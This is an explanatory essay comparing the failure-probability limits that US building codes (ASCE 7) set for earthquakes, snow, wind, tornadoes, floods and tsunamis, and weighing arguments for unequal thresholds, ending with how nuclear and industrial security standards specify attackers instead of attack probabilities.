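For an ordinary building, the yearly limits are 2 in 10,000 for earthquakes and 3 in 100,000 for snow or wind, a ratio of about seven. The two limits count different events, so this ratio does not show that ASCE accepts seven times as much risk from earthquakes as from snow.

The earthquake limit applies to the partial or total collapse of a building, while the snow limit applies to the failure of a single member, such as a beam or column. In the calculations behind the current snow loads, a steel roof beam counts as failed when it yields, meaning it starts to bend permanently. The beam may sag and need replacing, but the roof can still stand.

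Engineers also expect members to yield, or deform beyond their elastic limit, in a strong earthquake, and the specified earthquake forces assume that the structure will absorb energy this way. Across most of the country, shaking as strong as the maximum considered earthquake occurs about once in 2,500 years. If at least one member yields each time, the yearly chance of yielding is at least 4 in 10,000, or 13 times the snow limit for a single member. Comparing members with members would therefore widen the gap beyond sevenfold wherever earthquakes govern the design.

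The earthquake targets also differ between member failure and collapse. ideCAD, a maker of structural design software, lists a 10% chance of collapse for an ordinary building and a 25% chance of a failure that could endanger individual lives.

The number of members in a building also complicates the comparison. A roof may have 100 beams, each with a small chance of yielding, so the chance that at least one yields can be higher than 3 in 100,000. The increase may be modest, because the same snowfall loads every beam and they tend to fail in the same winters. To judge whether the difference between hazards is justified, an engineer would first have to find the true ratio for collapse by modeling whole buildings under snow and wind.

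### From equally rare earthquakes to equal risk

The 1% target for collapse is fairly recent. Before 1997, US building codes used earthquake maps loosely based on shaking with a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years. Critics said this was too lenient in the central and eastern states, where strong earthquakes are infrequent. The 1997 maps therefore used a 2% chance for most of the country. Engineers could design for two-thirds of the mapped shaking because they judged that a building would survive about 1.5 times the shaking it was designed for.

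Designing for equally rare shaking doesn't give every building the same risk, because collapse doesn't always begin exactly at the mapped level. *Risk-Targeted versus Current Seismic Design Maps for the Conterminous United States* (Luco, Ellingwood and colleagues, 2007) gives two reasons why collapse levels vary. Two earthquakes with the same peak force can shake a building in different patterns, and construction quality varies, so one building may collapse below the mapped level while another survives far above it.

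A curve describes this uncertainty by giving the chance of collapse at each strength of shaking. Computer simulations of buildings that meet the code suggested a chance of about 10% at the mapped level, and the curve starts from that figure. With the estimated spread, the chance is about 4% at two-thirds of the mapped level and 34% at twice that level.

Suppose two towns each have a 2% chance in 50 years of an earthquake that reaches the mapped level of shaking. In the first town the shaking would only just reach that level, while in the second it would be twice as strong. Both towns have the same value on an equal-rarity map, because the map shows how often shaking exceeds a level but not by how much. Leaving weaker earthquakes aside, the chance of collapse over the 50 years is 2% × 10% = 0.2% in the first town and 2% × 34% = 0.7% in the second.

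A risk-targeted map corrects for this. Mapmakers combine the collapse curve with how often each strength of shaking occurs locally, then adjust the design level until the building has a 1% chance of collapse in 50 years. Luco and colleagues found that this would lower the mapped shaking by as much as 30% near Charleston, South Carolina, on the Oregon coast and in the New Madrid Seismic Zone in the central United States. Almost everywhere else, the change was under 15%. ASCE adopted risk-targeted maps in its 2010 edition, and they entered the International Building Code in 2012, according to NEHRP's *SeismicWaves* (2012), a newsletter of the federal earthquake programme.

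The uniform 1% collapse risk depends on using the same collapse curve everywhere. *Modifications to risk-targeted seismic design maps for subduction and near-fault hazards* (2015) warns that designs may not be safe enough where the local geology differs greatly from the conditions the curve is based on. The target also covers only collapse. Cook, Liel and colleagues (2019) found in *Implications of seismic design values for economic losses* that buildings with the same collapse risk can have different expected repair costs, depending on site and building type.

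### The exception near active faults

The largest departure from the 1% target came from a separate rule that capped the design level near very active faults, such as the San Andreas Fault in California. The risk-targeted maps showed very strong shaking there, but since 1997 mapmakers had limited the design level to a value calculated from the large earthquakes that geologists expect on each known fault. One official reason was to avoid drastic changes to design levels in coastal California.

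The cap raised the risk of collapse, but the standard did not state by how much. Luco, Liu and Rukstales (2017) calculated the risk in *A Risk-Targeted Alternative to Deterministic Capping of Maximum Considered Earthquake Ground Motion*, using the maps that ASCE adopted in its 2016 edition. In the capped areas, home to 11–12 million people, the chance of collapse was generally 2–3% in 50 years. It reached 9.5% in places, which is about 1 in 500 a year, or ten times the stated target. The risk from earthquakes alone therefore varied by more than the apparent gap between earthquakes and snow.

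The cap was the 84th percentile of the shaking expected from the fault's characteristic earthquake, so about one such earthquake in six would exceed it at a given site. Where a fault ruptures often, shaking at the design level is not very rare. Along parts of the San Andreas Fault, the mapped shaking recurred every 181 years on average, compared with roughly 2,500 years across most of the country.

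The 2017 paper proposes replacing the cap with an explicit risk target that rises with the hazard, from a 1% chance in 50 years to about 3%. For more than 90% of people in the capped areas, the design level would change by no more than 20%. Most Californian buildings would need about the same strength as before, but the standard would state how much extra risk it allows. People near active faults would still have less protection than everyone else, and someone would have to justify the 3% figure.

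### Snow

Snow loads had the same flaw as the early earthquake maps. Engineers used to take the snow load expected once in 50 years and multiply it by 1.6. Researchers derived that factor in 1980 by averaging snow behaviour at eight places, so it gave too much protection in some regions and too little in others.

Multiplying the 50-year snow load by 1.6 gives more than enough margin in Minneapolis but too little in Baltimore. Minneapolis has snow on the ground for much of every winter, and its worst winters are not much worse than its typical ones. Baltimore often has little snow because it melts between storms, but a few heavy storms in an unusually cold spell can leave a large load. The heaviest loads on record in the two cities are similar.

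For the 2022 edition, researchers simulated snow loads and beam strengths at nearly 8,000 measurement sites to find the load at each site that gives the target β. Baltimore's design ground snow load for ordinary buildings rose from 40 pounds per square foot (25 multiplied by 1.6) to 60. The total load on a typical roof there rose by 30%, but two sample buildings cost only about 1% more. In most places, roof loads changed by between −5% and +15%. The 2024 International Building Code also uses the new snow load maps, according to BD+C's *Snow load design changes in ASCE/SEI 7-22* (2025).

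The design snow load no longer has the same return period everywhere, because keeping the chance of failure the same requires designing for a rarer load in some climates than in others. The return period of the design event alone is therefore a misleading measure of how strict a standard is.

### Wind and tornadoes

ASCE changed its wind maps in 2010 to make the risk of structural failure more consistent. For decades the wind chapters left out tornadoes, which killed more Americans between 1950 and 2011 than earthquakes and hurricanes combined. The 2022 edition added a tornado chapter, but it applies only to Risk Categories III and IV, which exclude most buildings.

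Even for those categories, the tornado chapter may change little. It covers tornadoes rated EF-0 to EF-2, the three weakest of the six grades on the Enhanced Fujita scale. Amoroso and colleagues calculated the uplift on the roof of a large Category III building in Mayfield, Kentucky, where a tornado wrecked a candle factory in December 2021. The tornado rules gave a pressure of 20.7 pounds per square foot, less than the 23.2 required by the ordinary wind rules. For a Category IV building, the tornado rules gave a pressure 24% higher than the ordinary wind rules did.

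The tornado damage in Mayfield was rated EF-4. According to the ASCE maps, winds that strong strike a given site there about once in 100,000 years. Amoroso and colleagues doubt that the risk from tornadoes is out of proportion to the risk from other hazards. They argue that tornadoes this strong are far rarer than the events engineers design for, and that one great Californian earthquake could make earthquakes the deadlier hazard.

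But 1 in 100,000 a year is close to the standard's own limit of 1.25 in 100,000 a year for the failure of one member in a Category III building. If every EF-4 tornado destroyed the building, weaker tornadoes, which are much more common, would have to cause almost no failures for the building to stay within that limit. Tornadoes also strike somewhere in the country every year, so a small risk at each site can still produce a large national death toll.

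Some press reports said the committee had limited the chapter to Categories III and IV because the building industry worried about costs. A committee member told Amoroso and colleagues that these reports included misquotations. The member said the committee set the limit after a study showed that tornadoes of EF-0 to EF-2 would govern the design only in those two categories.

### Floods

Flood loads remained further from the common target than snow or wind loads. Until 2023, ASCE 7 based flood loads on the 100-year flood, which has a 1% chance of occurring in any year. A building that stands for 50 years has about a 40% chance of experiencing at least one such flood.

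On exposed coasts, engineers multiplied the load from that flood by 2.0. The commentary in ASCE's *Minimum Design Loads and Associated Criteria for Buildings and Other Structures* (2018) says this factor came from simulated hurricanes at 11 coastal sites and gave roughly the same reliability as the wind rules. The factor was only 1.0 for the above-ground parts of buildings on river floodplains, so a slightly larger flood would exceed the design load and use up some of the margin in the building's strength.

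The committee for the flood chapter later concluded that loads from the 100-year flood did not meet the standard's reliability targets. It reported this in a public comment to the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which InsuranceNewsNet published as *American Society of Civil Engineers 7 Flood Load Technical Committee Issues Public*.

In May 2023, the society issued a supplement that ASCE (2023) calls the most significant change to the flood provisions since the standard began. ACHR News' *ASCE Unveils Update That Includes New Flood Provisions* reports that buildings in Category II and above must now be designed for the 500-year flood. Such a flood has about a 10% chance of occurring in 50 years. Flood design now also depends on a building's risk category, as design for other hazards does.

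The next full edition is due in 2028, and ASCE accepted proposals for it from the public until 1 December 2024.

### Tsunamis

US codes had not covered tsunamis, so the committee had no existing practice to follow when it added a tsunami chapter in 2016. The chapter applies in Alaska, Washington, Oregon, California and Hawaii, and is intended mainly to protect buildings in Categories III and IV. It also covers refuges, which are tall buildings where people can climb above the water when they have no time to reach high ground.

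Engineers design for a tsunami with a 2% chance of being exceeded in 50 years. Chock calculated how often an outer column that met the new rules would fail. A tsunami's force on a column depends on the water's density, depth and speed, and on the width of the obstruction, including trapped debris. Since deeper water tends to flow faster, doubling the depth roughly quadruples the force.

The calculation used Monte Carlo simulation. In each trial, a computer drew random values for the deepest water in 50 years, the water's density, the amount of debris, the errors in the flow estimates and the strength of the column. The column failed if the force exceeded its strength. The share of trials that ended in failure gave the probability of failure, which converts to β. Each case had at least a million trials. Refuges had up to 250 million because their columns fail so rarely that fewer trials would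 give an imprecise answer.

| Type of building | β over 50 years | Chance that the column fails in 50 years | Chance that it fails in the maximum considered tsunami |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category II | 2.74 | 0.31% | 7.5% |
| Category III | 2.87 | 0.21% | 5% |
| Category IV | 3.03 | 0.13% | 3% |
| Refuge | 3.68 | 0.05% | Below 1% |

Buildings in Categories III and IV perform better than those in Category II partly because engineers multiply their design force by 1.25. For refuges, engineers also increase the design water depth by 30%.

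Chock concludes that the tsunami rules give a reliability similar to or better than the earthquake rules. For Category II buildings, the probability of failure in the maximum considered event is 7.5% for tsunami and 10% for earthquake. Over 50 years, however, the tsunami figure is about a third of the earthquake figure. The total risk also depends on how often weaker and stronger events occur and how the building performs in them.

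Chock notes that the tsunami figures are for the failure of one outer column, which need not spread, while the earthquake figures are for collapse. Snow is a more direct comparison because both targets are for individual structural members. In Category II, the tsunami-loaded column has a 0.31% chance of failing in 50 years, compared with 0.135% for the snow-loaded beam, so the ratio is about two rather than seven. In Category III, it is a little over three.

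The results depend on Chock's model, which treats the random quantities as independent and uses typical sites on the Californian coast. They also apply only where the tsunami load determines the size of the column. If another load requires a stronger column, the chance of failure is lower.

### Large dams

The earthquake chapter of ASCE 7 leaves hydraulic structures such as dams to other regulations. For a large dam above a populated valley, engineers commonly design for specified extreme events instead of a target failure probability. The design flood is often the "probable maximum flood", an estimate of the worst flood that the local weather and terrain could reasonably produce. The design earthquake is usually either the largest that nearby faults could credibly produce or one with a very long return period.

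Neither choice shows whether the dam is equally safe against both hazards. A "maximum" flood has no stated probability, and the largest credible earthquake may recur every few centuries on one fault and every 50,000 years on another. As with the caps near the San Andreas Fault, designs based on a worst case can carry very different risks. To compare the flood and earthquake risks, an engineer would have to estimate how often each hazard could breach the dam, including events larger than those it was designed for.

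## Deciding whether different hazards may have different thresholds

For an ordinary building, ASCE 7 allows a yearly probability of collapse in an earthquake about seven times the probability it allows for the failure of one structural member under snow or wind. Engineers have five main reasons for setting different limits for different hazards: past practice tolerated the difference, protection against some hazards costs more, engineers understand some hazards less well, people choose to expose themselves to some hazards, and many deaths at once may be worse than the same number spread out. Some of these reasons favour a looser limit for earthquakes, and others favour a stricter one.

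### Past practice

The gap goes back at least to 1980, when the National Bureau of Standards' *Special Publication 577*, by Bruce Ellingwood and three other engineers, proposed a common set of load factors for all building materials. The engineers calculated the reliability index β for many beams, columns and other members that met the rules at the time, then chose targets close to typical values for existing designs.

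| Loads on the member | Target β | Chance of failure in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| The building's weight plus occupants and furniture, or plus snow | 3.0 | 1 in 740 |
| Combinations that include wind | 2.5 | 1 in 160 |
| Combinations that include an earthquake | 1.75 | 1 in 25 |

Failure here means a member reaches a limit such as yielding, which may not lead to collapse. Even so, the earthquake target allows about 30 times the chance of failure that the snow target does.

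The argument for keeping such differences is that buildings that met the old rules had performed satisfactorily, and a committee should change working rules only with good reason. New rules should therefore keep roughly the old reliability, even if it varies between hazards. Ellingwood and colleagues added that the low values for wind might be partly an artefact of the calculations, which left out the wind load carried by cladding and the load that weak members pass to stronger ones.

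Satisfactory performance is weak evidence of earthquake safety, because few buildings have been through an earthquake as strong as the one their engineers designed for. By contrast, every building carries its own weight every day, and many roofs carry snow every winter. Past practice is therefore least informative about earthquakes, the hazard with the lowest target. It was also inconsistent for earthquakes. A typical steel beam had a β of 2.0 in Boston, which means a 2% chance of failure in 50 years, and a β of 1.5 in Los Angeles, which means a 7% chance.

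Keith Porter, an engineer at the University of Colorado Boulder, makes a more general objection in *Ethical and Efficient Infrastructure Resilience* (2019). He applies David Hume's principle that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". The fact that a code allows a certain level of risk doesn't show that it should.

A committee can reply that it needs a starting point, and that existing practice at least has a track record. According to the National Academies' *Risk-Informed Approaches to Safety Regulation*, no one knows exactly what failure rate society would accept for buildings, and engineers have typically set targets for high-consequence events by judgement and somewhat arbitrarily.

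Ellingwood and colleagues gave the profession four options: show that the wind and earthquake calculations are conservative, show that the limits for gravity loads are stricter than necessary, explain why less safety is appropriate against wind and earthquakes, or raise the wind and earthquake loads. They saw arguments for and against each and called for a "profession-wide debate". Porter finds no sign of that debate in 2007, when Luco and colleagues based the 1% collapse target on the risk implicit in earlier rules. Precedent was a good reason to keep the gap in safety while engineers studied it, but it is a poor reason to keep it for more than 40 years.

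### The cost of safety

Cost is a stronger argument for different thresholds. A society that spends on safety until further protection costs more than it saves will leave more risk from hazards that are more expensive to protect against.

Protection tends to cost more against loads that vary a lot. In the previous section's snow example, a beam needed a mean strength of 110 to reach a β of 3.0 against a load with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 16. If the standard deviation rises to 50, equal to the mean, the beam needs a mean strength of about 204 for the same β, and a strength of 140 gives a β of only 1.75. Ellingwood and colleagues estimate the standard deviation at 30–40% of the mean for wind loads and more than 100% for earthquake loads.

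Most structural codes don't account for this cost explicitly. Vrouwenvelder explains in *Target reliabilities in codes of practice* that code-writers usually assess the consequences of failure roughly and then specify a reasonable level of reliability. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an international group that publishes a model code, also considers what the extra safety would cost. The table below gives the yearly targets from JCSS's *Target Reliability*. Köhler (2025) says in *Target Reliability II* that the international standard ISO 2394 uses the same values.

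| Relative cost of extra safety | Minor consequences, such as a silo | Moderate consequences, such as an apartment building | Large consequences, such as a hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | β 3.1, 1 in 1,000 | β 3.3, 1 in 2,000 | β 3.7, 1 in 10,000 |
| Normal | β 3.7, 1 in 10,000 | β 4.2, 1 in 100,000 | β 4.4, 1 in 200,000 |
| Small | β 4.2, 1 in 100,000 | β 4.4, 1 in 200,000 | β 4.7, 1 in 1 million |

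These β values cover one year, so they are not comparable with the 50-year values in ASCE 7. They also assume that the builder follows the design, and they exclude failures from human error. JCSS measures consequences by dividing the combined cost of construction and direct failure by the cost of construction. Consequences are minor if this ratio is below 2, moderate from 2 to 5 and large from 5 to 10. Above 10, JCSS recommends a full cost-benefit analysis, which may show that nobody should build the structure.

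The targets come from the same kind of calculation van Dantzig made for dikes, with structural strength in place of dike height. JCSS recommends a lower reliability class where the standard deviation of the load or the resistance exceeds about 40% of the mean, as for earthquakes, because high reliability would then be prohibitively expensive. For an apartment building, moving from normal to large cost raises the limit 50-fold, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2,000 a year. Where both standard deviations are below 10% of the mean, as for most permanent loads, JCSS recommends a higher class because the extra safety costs very little.

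Many critics worry that such calculations treat deaths as one more expense. Holicky, Diamantidis and Sykora conclude in *Determination of target safety for structures* that economic arguments seem to drive design strategies more than human safety criteria do. A family whose building is expensive to strengthen would bear a higher risk for that reason alone.

Köhler responds with a separate minimum for life safety, which requires society to keep investing in strength as long as preventing another death costs less than society is willing to pay. This puts the same price on a life whatever the hazard, but the permitted probabilities still differ because the same money prevents fewer deaths from some hazards. A limit on individual risk, like HSE's, would also protect the family.

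The cost of earthquake safety is also debatable. By Porter's figures, designing a building for 1.6 times the standard earthquake force adds about 1% or less to construction costs. On Luco and colleagues' collapse curve, making a building even 1.5 times as strong would reduce its chance of collapse in the maximum considered earthquake from 10% to about 4%.

Porter also describes a National Institute of Building Sciences study that looked for the building strength that minimizes the total cost to society of construction and future losses. In some places, that strength was up to three times the code minimum for earthquakes. The extra protection would save about $4 for every $1 spent. Cost is therefore a valid reason for a looser limit for earthquakes than for snow, but these estimates suggest that the present earthquake limit is too loose in some places.

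### How well engineers understand the hazard

Engineers have far more records of snow and wind than of very strong earthquakes, so their estimates of earthquake risk are less certain. Someone could argue that earthquakes should have a looser limit because engineers make cautious assumptions when they lack data. If those assumptions make the calculated risk higher than the true risk, a building whose calculated risk exceeds the normal limit may still meet it in reality.

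But the true risk may also be higher than the estimate. Suppose a building's yearly chance of collapse is equally likely to be 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 50,000. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 1 in 10,000, but the average is about 1 in 3,800 because almost all of it comes from the higher risk. This kind of uncertainty is a reason for more caution.

If cautious assumptions inflate a risk estimate, engineers should correct the estimate rather than loosen the limit. Otherwise nobody can tell how much of a looser limit compensates for caution and how much accepts extra risk. A regulator who has already relaxed the limit because of cost shouldn't relax it again for uncertainty, even if designing for every uncertainty would be too expensive.

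Lack of knowledge also differs from natural variation. Research can improve estimates of how often a fault ruptures, but it can't make the earthquakes more regular. If a regulator loosens a limit because data are scarce, it should tighten the limit as the data improve.

### Whether people chose the risk

Starr inferred from accident statistics that people accept much higher risks from activities they choose than from those they don't. If regulators should respect such choices, and people choose to live near active faults, then a looser limit on earthquake risk is defensible.

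The second premise is doubtful. A tenant in Los Angeles probably knows that the city has earthquakes but can't see how much steel is in the frame, and schoolchildren don't choose their school's design. The seismologist Lucy Jones, whom Porter quotes, says that city councils and mayors often don't know that the code aims mainly to save lives rather than keep buildings usable. She also says that most members of a building owners' association would like a stricter code, because they don't want to own a building that an earthquake would destroy but can't afford to build above the code while their competitors build to the minimum.

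Residents partly choose their general level of danger when they choose a city, but this does not justify a looser limit for earthquakes alone, because it applies to other hazards too. Someone who moves to Minneapolis accepts heavy snow as much as someone who moves to Los Angeles accepts earthquakes, so choice could justify a looser limit for both hazards or for neither.

### Many deaths at once

An earthquake can damage thousands of buildings in a minute. Suppose a city has 10,000 buildings, each with a 2 in 10,000 chance of collapsing each year, so that two collapse in an average year. If the collapses are independent, rescuers can deal with them one or two at a time. If they all come from an earthquake that strikes once every 500 years, 1,000 buildings collapse on the same day, when many hospitals are damaged and roads are blocked.

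If simultaneous collapses do more harm than separate ones, and a limit should reflect the total harm, then each building needs a stricter limit for hazards that strike many buildings together. This would justify different limits, but with the gap in the opposite direction from ASCE's. For damage short of collapse, Porter estimates that a major earthquake would impair 25% of buildings at the normal design strength but only 6% at 1.5 times that strength.

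Giving extra weight to deaths in large disasters can lead to more deaths overall. A death is no worse for the person who dies because other people die too. If a regulator counts every death in a disaster as two, it might spend money on preventing a disaster that would kill 100 people when the same money could have saved 150 people from separate accidents. Porter cites research by Slovic and colleagues from 1981 showing that people care about dread and the potential for catastrophe as well as the number of deaths. This explains why disasters attract attention, but not how much weight a regulator should give them.

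A better approach is to count the additional harm directly, including injured people who die because no ambulance reaches them and families who lose both home and work. Every death then counts equally, and a hazard that overwhelms rescuers still gets a stricter limit. Snow complicates the comparison because one storm can load every roof in a region, so the two hazards differ only in degree.

### Counting every death equally

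The broadest objection to unequal limits is that a death counts the same whatever causes it. Porter quotes the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's principle that every person should count for one and nobody for more than one. Suppose a regulator requires builders to spend $50 million for each life saved from snow, when $5 million would save a life from earthquakes. Moving $50 million from snow to earthquakes would save ten people and lose one.

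This is a strong argument against spending very different amounts per life, but it doesn't show that the probabilities should be equal. If the next life costs $50 million to save from earthquakes and $5 million to save from snow, requiring the two probabilities to match could waste lives in the same way. Counting deaths equally means spending until the next life costs the same to save from either hazard, and the permitted probabilities will then usually differ.

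Money saved on protection against one hazard isn't always available to reduce another. A developer who saves on roof beams may keep the savings, and a city can't spend them on safer roads. Within one building, though, the engineer can often use the same budget to strengthen the frame instead of the roof.

Porter estimates that earthquakes kill about 0.1 in 100,000 people a year who spend 40 hours a week in new buildings. Car accidents killed 11 in 100,000 Americans in 2009, and accidents at work killed 32 in 100,000 roofers in 2011. Someone who wanted only to save lives might therefore spend the next dollar on roads. Porter's economic case for stronger buildings also counts property damage, injuries and other losses, so his ratio of $4 saved for every $1 spent doesn't show that stronger buildings save lives cheaply.

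Porter allows exceptions to equal counting. He cites the Belmont Report, a 1979 American report on research ethics, to show that people place extra value on protecting the vulnerable. That could justify stricter limits for a school or a nursing home, but those limits would apply to snow and wind as much as to earthquakes.

### What the public expects in an earthquake

*Not Safe Enough* (Cox and Porter, 2018) reports a survey of how people want new buildings in California and the New Madrid Seismic Zone to perform in earthquakes. Porter's 2019 presentation gives 804 responses to a question about how a new building should perform after "the Big One".

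The survey also asked what respondents would pay for a building that people could still occupy or use after the earthquake. Porter expresses the amounts as an extra $10, $30 or $100 on a $2,000 mortgage payment (0.5%, 1.5% or 5%). The Seismological Society of America's *Researchers Seek New Ways to Improve Earthquake Risk Communications* reports that most respondents to Porter's web survey preferred stricter codes that would keep new buildings habitable and functional.

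Porter estimates that construction accounts for 30–40% of the price of a home in expensive parts of California. If extra strength adds 1% to the construction cost and the rest of the price stays the same, the payment rises by $6–8, which is less than the smallest increase he gives. But keeping a building usable can cost more than strengthening its frame, because water pipes, lifts and ceilings also have to survive.

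Porter got a similar result from a San Francisco committee considering older buildings. He expected it to favour voluntary strengthening to a minimum level of safety, but according to the Seismological Society of America, it wanted compulsory strengthening to the highest level, with owners and tenants sharing the cost.

Davis and Porter (2016), in *The Public's Role in Seismic Design Provisions*, argue that engineers have a professional duty to find out such preferences. They read ASCE's code of ethics as implicitly requiring a reasonable effort to ask the public, whose lives and livelihoods are at stake. In *Safe Enough?*, Porter (2016) also challenges the traditional view among earthquake engineers that the public won't pay for greater resistance and should have no role in setting the code's aims.

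These results are good evidence that many people expect more than the code provides, but weaker evidence about the gap between hazards. The questions concerned earthquakes, and people might also want roofs that survive heavier snow if asked. The amounts were hypothetical, and much of the demand was for buildings that remain usable, which is a stricter aim than preventing collapse. Researchers could learn how people would set limits for different hazards by asking them to divide a fixed sum between earthquakes, snow and wind.

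### Places with both strong winds and earthquakes

Setting a separate limit for each hazard can also hide the total risk to a building. Under the 2005 edition of ASCE 7, engineers calculated wind and earthquake loads separately and designed for whichever was more demanding. *Safety of Structures in Strong Winds and Earthquakes* (Duthinh and Simiu, 2009) found that with this approach, the risk of exceeding a design limit could be up to twice as high in places with both hazards as in places where one dominates.

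This is because the risks add up. Suppose the yearly limit is 1 in 10,000 for each hazard. In a windy town with almost no earthquakes, a building exactly at the wind limit has a total risk of barely more than 1 in 10,000. In a town where wind and earthquakes require the same strength, the building is at both limits and its total risk is about 2 in 10,000. If one hazard requires more strength, the building is stronger than it needs to be against the other, and its total risk falls between these figures.

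Duthinh and Simiu say the conclusion holds even though ASCE 7 defines failure differently for wind and earthquakes. They propose changing the rules so that a building in a place with both hazards is at no greater risk than a building in a place where one hazard dominates.

A limit on the total risk can still allow a looser limit for one hazard. In the simple cost model used for dikes, it is cheapest to divide the total in proportion to the cost of halving each risk. If halving the earthquake risk costs twice as much as halving the wind risk, a total of 3 in 10,000 a year would be split into 2 in 10,000 for earthquakes and 1 in 10,000 for wind. This assumes that a failure from either hazard does the same harm and that each safety measure reduces only one of the risks, but in a real building a stronger frame often reduces both.

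### A test for unequal limits

A regulator who proposes different limits for different hazards should name the reason, check that it applies more to one hazard than to the others, and check that it justifies the size of the gap. The stated gap between the limits for earthquakes and snow is sevenfold.

Precedent cannot justify the size of the gap between the earthquake and snow limits, because it would support whatever gap the old rules contained. Choice does not justify a gap either, because it applies equally to both hazards. Limited knowledge applies more to earthquakes, but it is as likely to support a stricter limit as a looser one. Earthquakes are also more likely to cause the harm that comes from simultaneous collapses, which supports a stricter limit.

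Cost is a reason to set a different threshold for earthquakes because their loads vary so much. A sevenfold gap is also well within the factor of 50 that JCSS would allow for an apartment building. But JCSS calls its values tentative, and they depend on only three classes of cost, a classification that Köhler describes as coarse and difficult to apply.

Under Van Dantzig's formula, if every collapse does the same harm, a risk threshold seven times higher for earthquakes than for snow is justified only if halving the earthquake risk costs seven times as much as halving the snow risk. If a collapse in an earthquake does twice as much harm because rescuers are overwhelmed, the same difference in cost justifies a threshold only three and a half times higher.

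Whether earthquakes and snow may have different limits also depends on the place. Where the most economical design is up to three times as strong as the code requires, cost can't justify the present earthquake limit. Elsewhere, Porter would keep the current minimum out of duty, whether or not it is the most efficient level. Setting the same gap between the earthquake and snow limits nationwide would therefore need another reason, such as treating people in different regions alike.

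## Setting a standard for deliberate attack

To compare limits for earthquakes and snow, engineers need to know roughly how often each hazard occurs. They rarely know this for deliberate attacks, a problem that also affects limits on AI misuse. Most engineering standards for security therefore describe an attacker and require the defences to stop that attacker, rather than setting a probability limit.

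### Why attack frequencies are unreliable

Accident calculations usually treat failures as random. If each of two backup pumps is out of order on 1 day in 1,000, and the faults are independent, both are out of order on only 1 day in a million, but a saboteur can disable both in one night. Norman Rasmussen, who led the first large US study of reactor accident risks, warned in 1976 that the assumption of randomness "is surely not valid" for deliberate acts, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010).

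Attackers also choose when to strike. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes an attacker who strikes only on a day when the chance of success is high enough. A patient attacker strikes less often than an impatient one, but each attack is more likely to succeed, so a site's average weakness over the year doesn't predict how an attack will go.

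A forecast of an attack can even become wrong because the attacker learns of it, whereas a hazard map doesn't affect earthquakes. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defenders will be ready for them and the bottom two because they probably won't work. He chooses the third, so the attacks that the experts thought most likely never happen.

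Past attacks are also a poor guide, because attacks on any one kind of facility are few and each may lead both sides to change their methods. By comparison, engineers can often estimate flood frequencies from 50 to 100 years of river measurements, and extend the record with geological traces of older floods. Expert judgement doesn't make up for the shortage of data on attacks. Brown and Cox cite Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting as evidence that experts predict the actions of foreign leaders and combatants slightly worse than random guessing.

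A US court accepted a similar argument in a dispute over the Limerick nuclear plant. It held that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had reasonably concluded that the methods then available could not meaningfully measure sabotage risk, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC*.

Attack statistics are more useful for a whole country than for one site. The security specialist Bruce Schneier, in *Terrorist Attacks and Comparable Risks, Part 1*, quotes an article that compares deaths from terrorism with a conventional limit of 1 in 100,000 a year. Deaths in the United States and Canada would have to rise 35-fold to reach that limit, so the average risk is about 1 in 3.5 million a year. This is a reasonable argument against a large general increase in counter-terrorism spending. It is much weaker for a nuclear plant, because the worst attacks have no precedent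 and the low death toll may partly reflect existing defences.

### The design-basis threat at nuclear plants

US nuclear regulation treats accidents and attacks differently. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses estimated frequencies for accidents. In 1998, its advisory committee recommended making a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year a fundamental goal, where core damage means severe damage to the reactor's fuel (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2000). The Commission's broader safety goals apply to reactor accidents, but its staff note that the goals do not address sabotage.

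A nuclear plant must be able to defeat sabotage by a design-basis threat, which is a specified attacker with given skills and equipment. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*, this requirement dates from 1979, and the Commission revises the threat when it thinks real attackers have changed.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope* gives the public description of the threat. The attackers have military training and are willing to kill or die. They may come in one or more groups, through more than one entrance, with silenced automatic weapons, explosives, and land and water vehicles. An insider may disable alarms for them or join the fighting. The threat also includes vehicle bombs on land or water and a cyber attack. Some operators must plan only for a reduced version, and those at certain spent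 fuel stores need not plan for a bomb carried by boat. The public text does not give the number of attackers or the likelihood of an attack.

An operator first works out which combinations of equipment an attacker would have to destroy to cause a dangerous release of radiation. It then arranges alarms, barriers and guards to protect at least part of every combination. If attackers need eight minutes after the first alarm to reach the last pump on their route, and guards can stop them within five, the defence works on that route. If a vehicle cuts the attackers' time to four minutes, the operator needs another barrier or closer guards. Plants check these plans with drills and mock attacks. The operator can do all of this without estimating how often people will attempt an attack.

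Geologists can estimate how often shaking will be stronger than in a plant's design earthquake, but nobody has an equivalent estimate of how often an attacker will be stronger than the design-basis threat. The regulator has to use threat intelligence and judgement to decide which attackers a private company should be able to stop.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal open for comment until 27 July, would keep the design-basis threat but remove the minimum of ten armed responders at each plant. Operators could rely partly on police or other outside forces, or wholly on them with the Commission's prior approval. Each member of the security force would have to take part in a full mock attack once every three years instead of every year.

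The proposal also replaces "high assurance" that the defences will work with "reasonable assurance". The commissioners decided in 2016 that the two phrases were equivalent in practice and that nobody should apply security rules with a "zero risk" mentality. Neither phrase specifies how often the defences may fail.

### Safety and security levels in industrial control

Factories, pipelines and power stations rely on industrial control systems, which are computers that read sensors and operate equipment such as valves. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes separate standards for their safety and security. IEC 61508 defines safety levels by the probability that a safety function fails. IEC 62443 defines security levels by the skill, resources and motivation of the attacker that the system must resist.

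Suppose a chemical vessel has an automatic relief valve. Pressure rises dangerously once in 10 years on average, and the valve fails to open 1 time in 1,000. The vessel then bursts about once in 10,000 years. If that is too often, the engineer can choose a valve system that fails 1 time in 10,000, which reduces the frequency to once in 100,000 years.

A security level doesn't fit into this calculation. A lower level might keep out a bored employee with ordinary computer skills, while a higher one might keep out a well-funded team that knows industrial equipment and is determined to damage the plant. The higher level is clearly better, but the engineer can't tell whether it makes a burst twice as rare or a hundred times as rare without knowing how many such teams exist and how many would target this plant.

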